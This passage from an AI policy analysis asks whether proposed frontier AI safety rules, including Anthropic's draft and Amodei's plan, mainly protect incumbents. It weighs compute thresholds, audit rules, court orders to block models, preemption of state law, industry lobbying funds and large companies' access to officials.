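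His worry about custom models is weaker. Most of them are far below 10^25 FLOP, and fine-tuning adds very little compute. A custom model would normally be covered only if its maker started with a very large model and the law counted the original training, as California's does on a literal reading. Congress could prevent this with one sentence, but it would have to weigh an objection that VandeHei and Allen attribute to safety advocates: people can download small models and customise them until few safeguards remain.

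The rules on evaluators would probably make compliance cheap. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest, least bothersome audits. Cheap audits are bad for safety, but they also reduce the advantage large companies get from fixed costs. A company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would have asked for strict audits from a short list of licensed firms. 凤凰网科技, relaying a Bloomberg interview from September, reports that Sacks would support limited transparency and audit standards if the auditors were truly independent of AI companies. So he and the safety advocates might agree that the draft's evaluators are too close to the laboratories.

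The limits on blocking a model would help incumbents more clearly. A court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Blocking a model with 100 million users would do more of that harm than blocking one with 10,000, so the more popular model would be harder to block even if both were equally dangerous. Large companies can also pay for a long case. But a start-up with one product would suffer most from a sudden order like the one against Fable 5, and it too would benefit from a hearing before a judge.

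Cimino compared the procedure to emergency orders on workplace safety. Mowshowitz points out that under the workplace law, a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the company. He argues that a dangerous AI model should likewise be taken offline before the case is argued. A fast temporary order followed by a prompt hearing would protect the public without keeping a small developer's product offline for months.

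Overriding state laws would save every covered company only a little duplicated work, because the three existing laws are so similar. The larger effect would be on future laws. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in November California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories, and Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would set a federal floor. States can add requirements to a floor, but Anthropic's original wording would have let them add much less. Monitors inside laboratories would mostly affect the largest ones.

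On these terms, the October draft would protect Anthropic from the government more than from start-ups. Hashim thinks the draft puts Anthropic's business interests ahead of its safety concerns, and the provisions on blocking and state law support his view. The argument that the draft would shut out smaller competitors depends on a missing size test or a careless rule on fine-tuning, and legislators could fix either.

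Amodei's November plan is harder to describe as self-protection, because it would give the government the blocking power that the draft had restricted. Its evaluators inside laboratories would add a substantial fixed cost. But the wait of 60 to 90 days would hurt the leading companies most, because they already use their newest models to build the next ones. Challengers would have up to three months to catch up if the wait applied only to the leaders, but applying it to every developer would help preserve the current ranking.

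In September Amodei had also asked for an antitrust exemption so that laboratories could discuss a coordinated slowdown. Sacks answered that companies have a basic duty to make their products safe and shouldn't bargain over it. His suspicion has some basis in economics, since competitors who agree to delay new products can also keep charging more for old ones. A waiting period that a public authority sets and enforces carries less of that risk than one the companies negotiate among themselves.

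### Spending to stop the rules

Most of the largest AI companies have opposed the stricter frontier safety laws, which one would not expect if those laws mainly protected incumbents. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047 in 2024, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into similar funds of its own.

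Anthropic was the main exception among the large laboratories, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Positions have also shifted. OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models in 2023 but later opposed SB 1047. Brockman helped fund the campaign against state laws, but in November 2026 he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote a memo in which they asked for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

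This opposition is evidence against the simplest version of the capture theory but doesn't refute it. Companies may misjudge their interests, or oppose a rule because it would hurt them, even if it would hurt their rivals more. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many start-ups, so its opposition fits Sacks's claim that smaller companies would be harmed. But it has also invested in OpenAI, so it stands to gain if large companies avoid regulation too.

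The large companies' influence is easier to see in what legislators removed. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. California legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Of the nine frameworks CSIS compared, the two least demanding were commitments companies signed at a summit in Seoul and an earlier proposal from Anthropic. Anthropic's proposal was the only one of the nine without security measures.

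A light law of this kind adds almost nothing to the leading laboratories' costs, but it adds little to a newcomer's either. When incumbents lobby to keep their own costs low, they also limit the competitive advantage they could get from the rules. The harm to the public is mainly a loss of safety.

### Access to officials

Small developers may be at a greater disadvantage when there is no published law. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described federal policy in June as a series of interventions in individual companies, with few published standards and little guidance. Companies had to ask what the government would accept, and it was unclear whom to ask.

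A large company can keep in touch with several government offices involved in AI and notice when influence moves from one to another. Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safeguards to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has no direct responsibility for testing AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then signed the letter that imposed export controls. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was holding his own technical meetings and thought the Treasury had become too involved. Several other officials who worked on AI were leaving.

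Amazon's part in the episode shows how valuable such access can be. Amazon's models compete with Anthropic's, but Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells Claude to its cloud customers, so a wish to hurt a rival is not the obvious explanation for its report. The weakness it reported was also real. Still, a start-up with the same finding would have been less likely to reach a cabinet secretary, and would have had more trouble getting officials to listen if its own model had come under suspicion.

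By June, according to CSIS, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI, the government's testing centre, evaluate their models before release. These companies learn which tests officials run and which results worry them, and can prepare their next models accordingly. Smaller developers without agreements learn this only if CAISI publishes it. The White House gave selected companies the same advantage when it showed them the unpublished August framework.

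Access did not always protect the companies that had it, as Anthropic found with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Case-by-case decisions favour companies on good terms with the officials in charge, and a large company can fall out with them. But a large company can also recover more easily, because it has the staff to build a new safeguard quickly, as Anthropic did.

A Washington office is also a fixed cost. SB 53 exempts small companies from its main duties, and anyone can read the text to check. Under an unwritten policy, the same companies would have to pay for advice to find out whether they were exempt.
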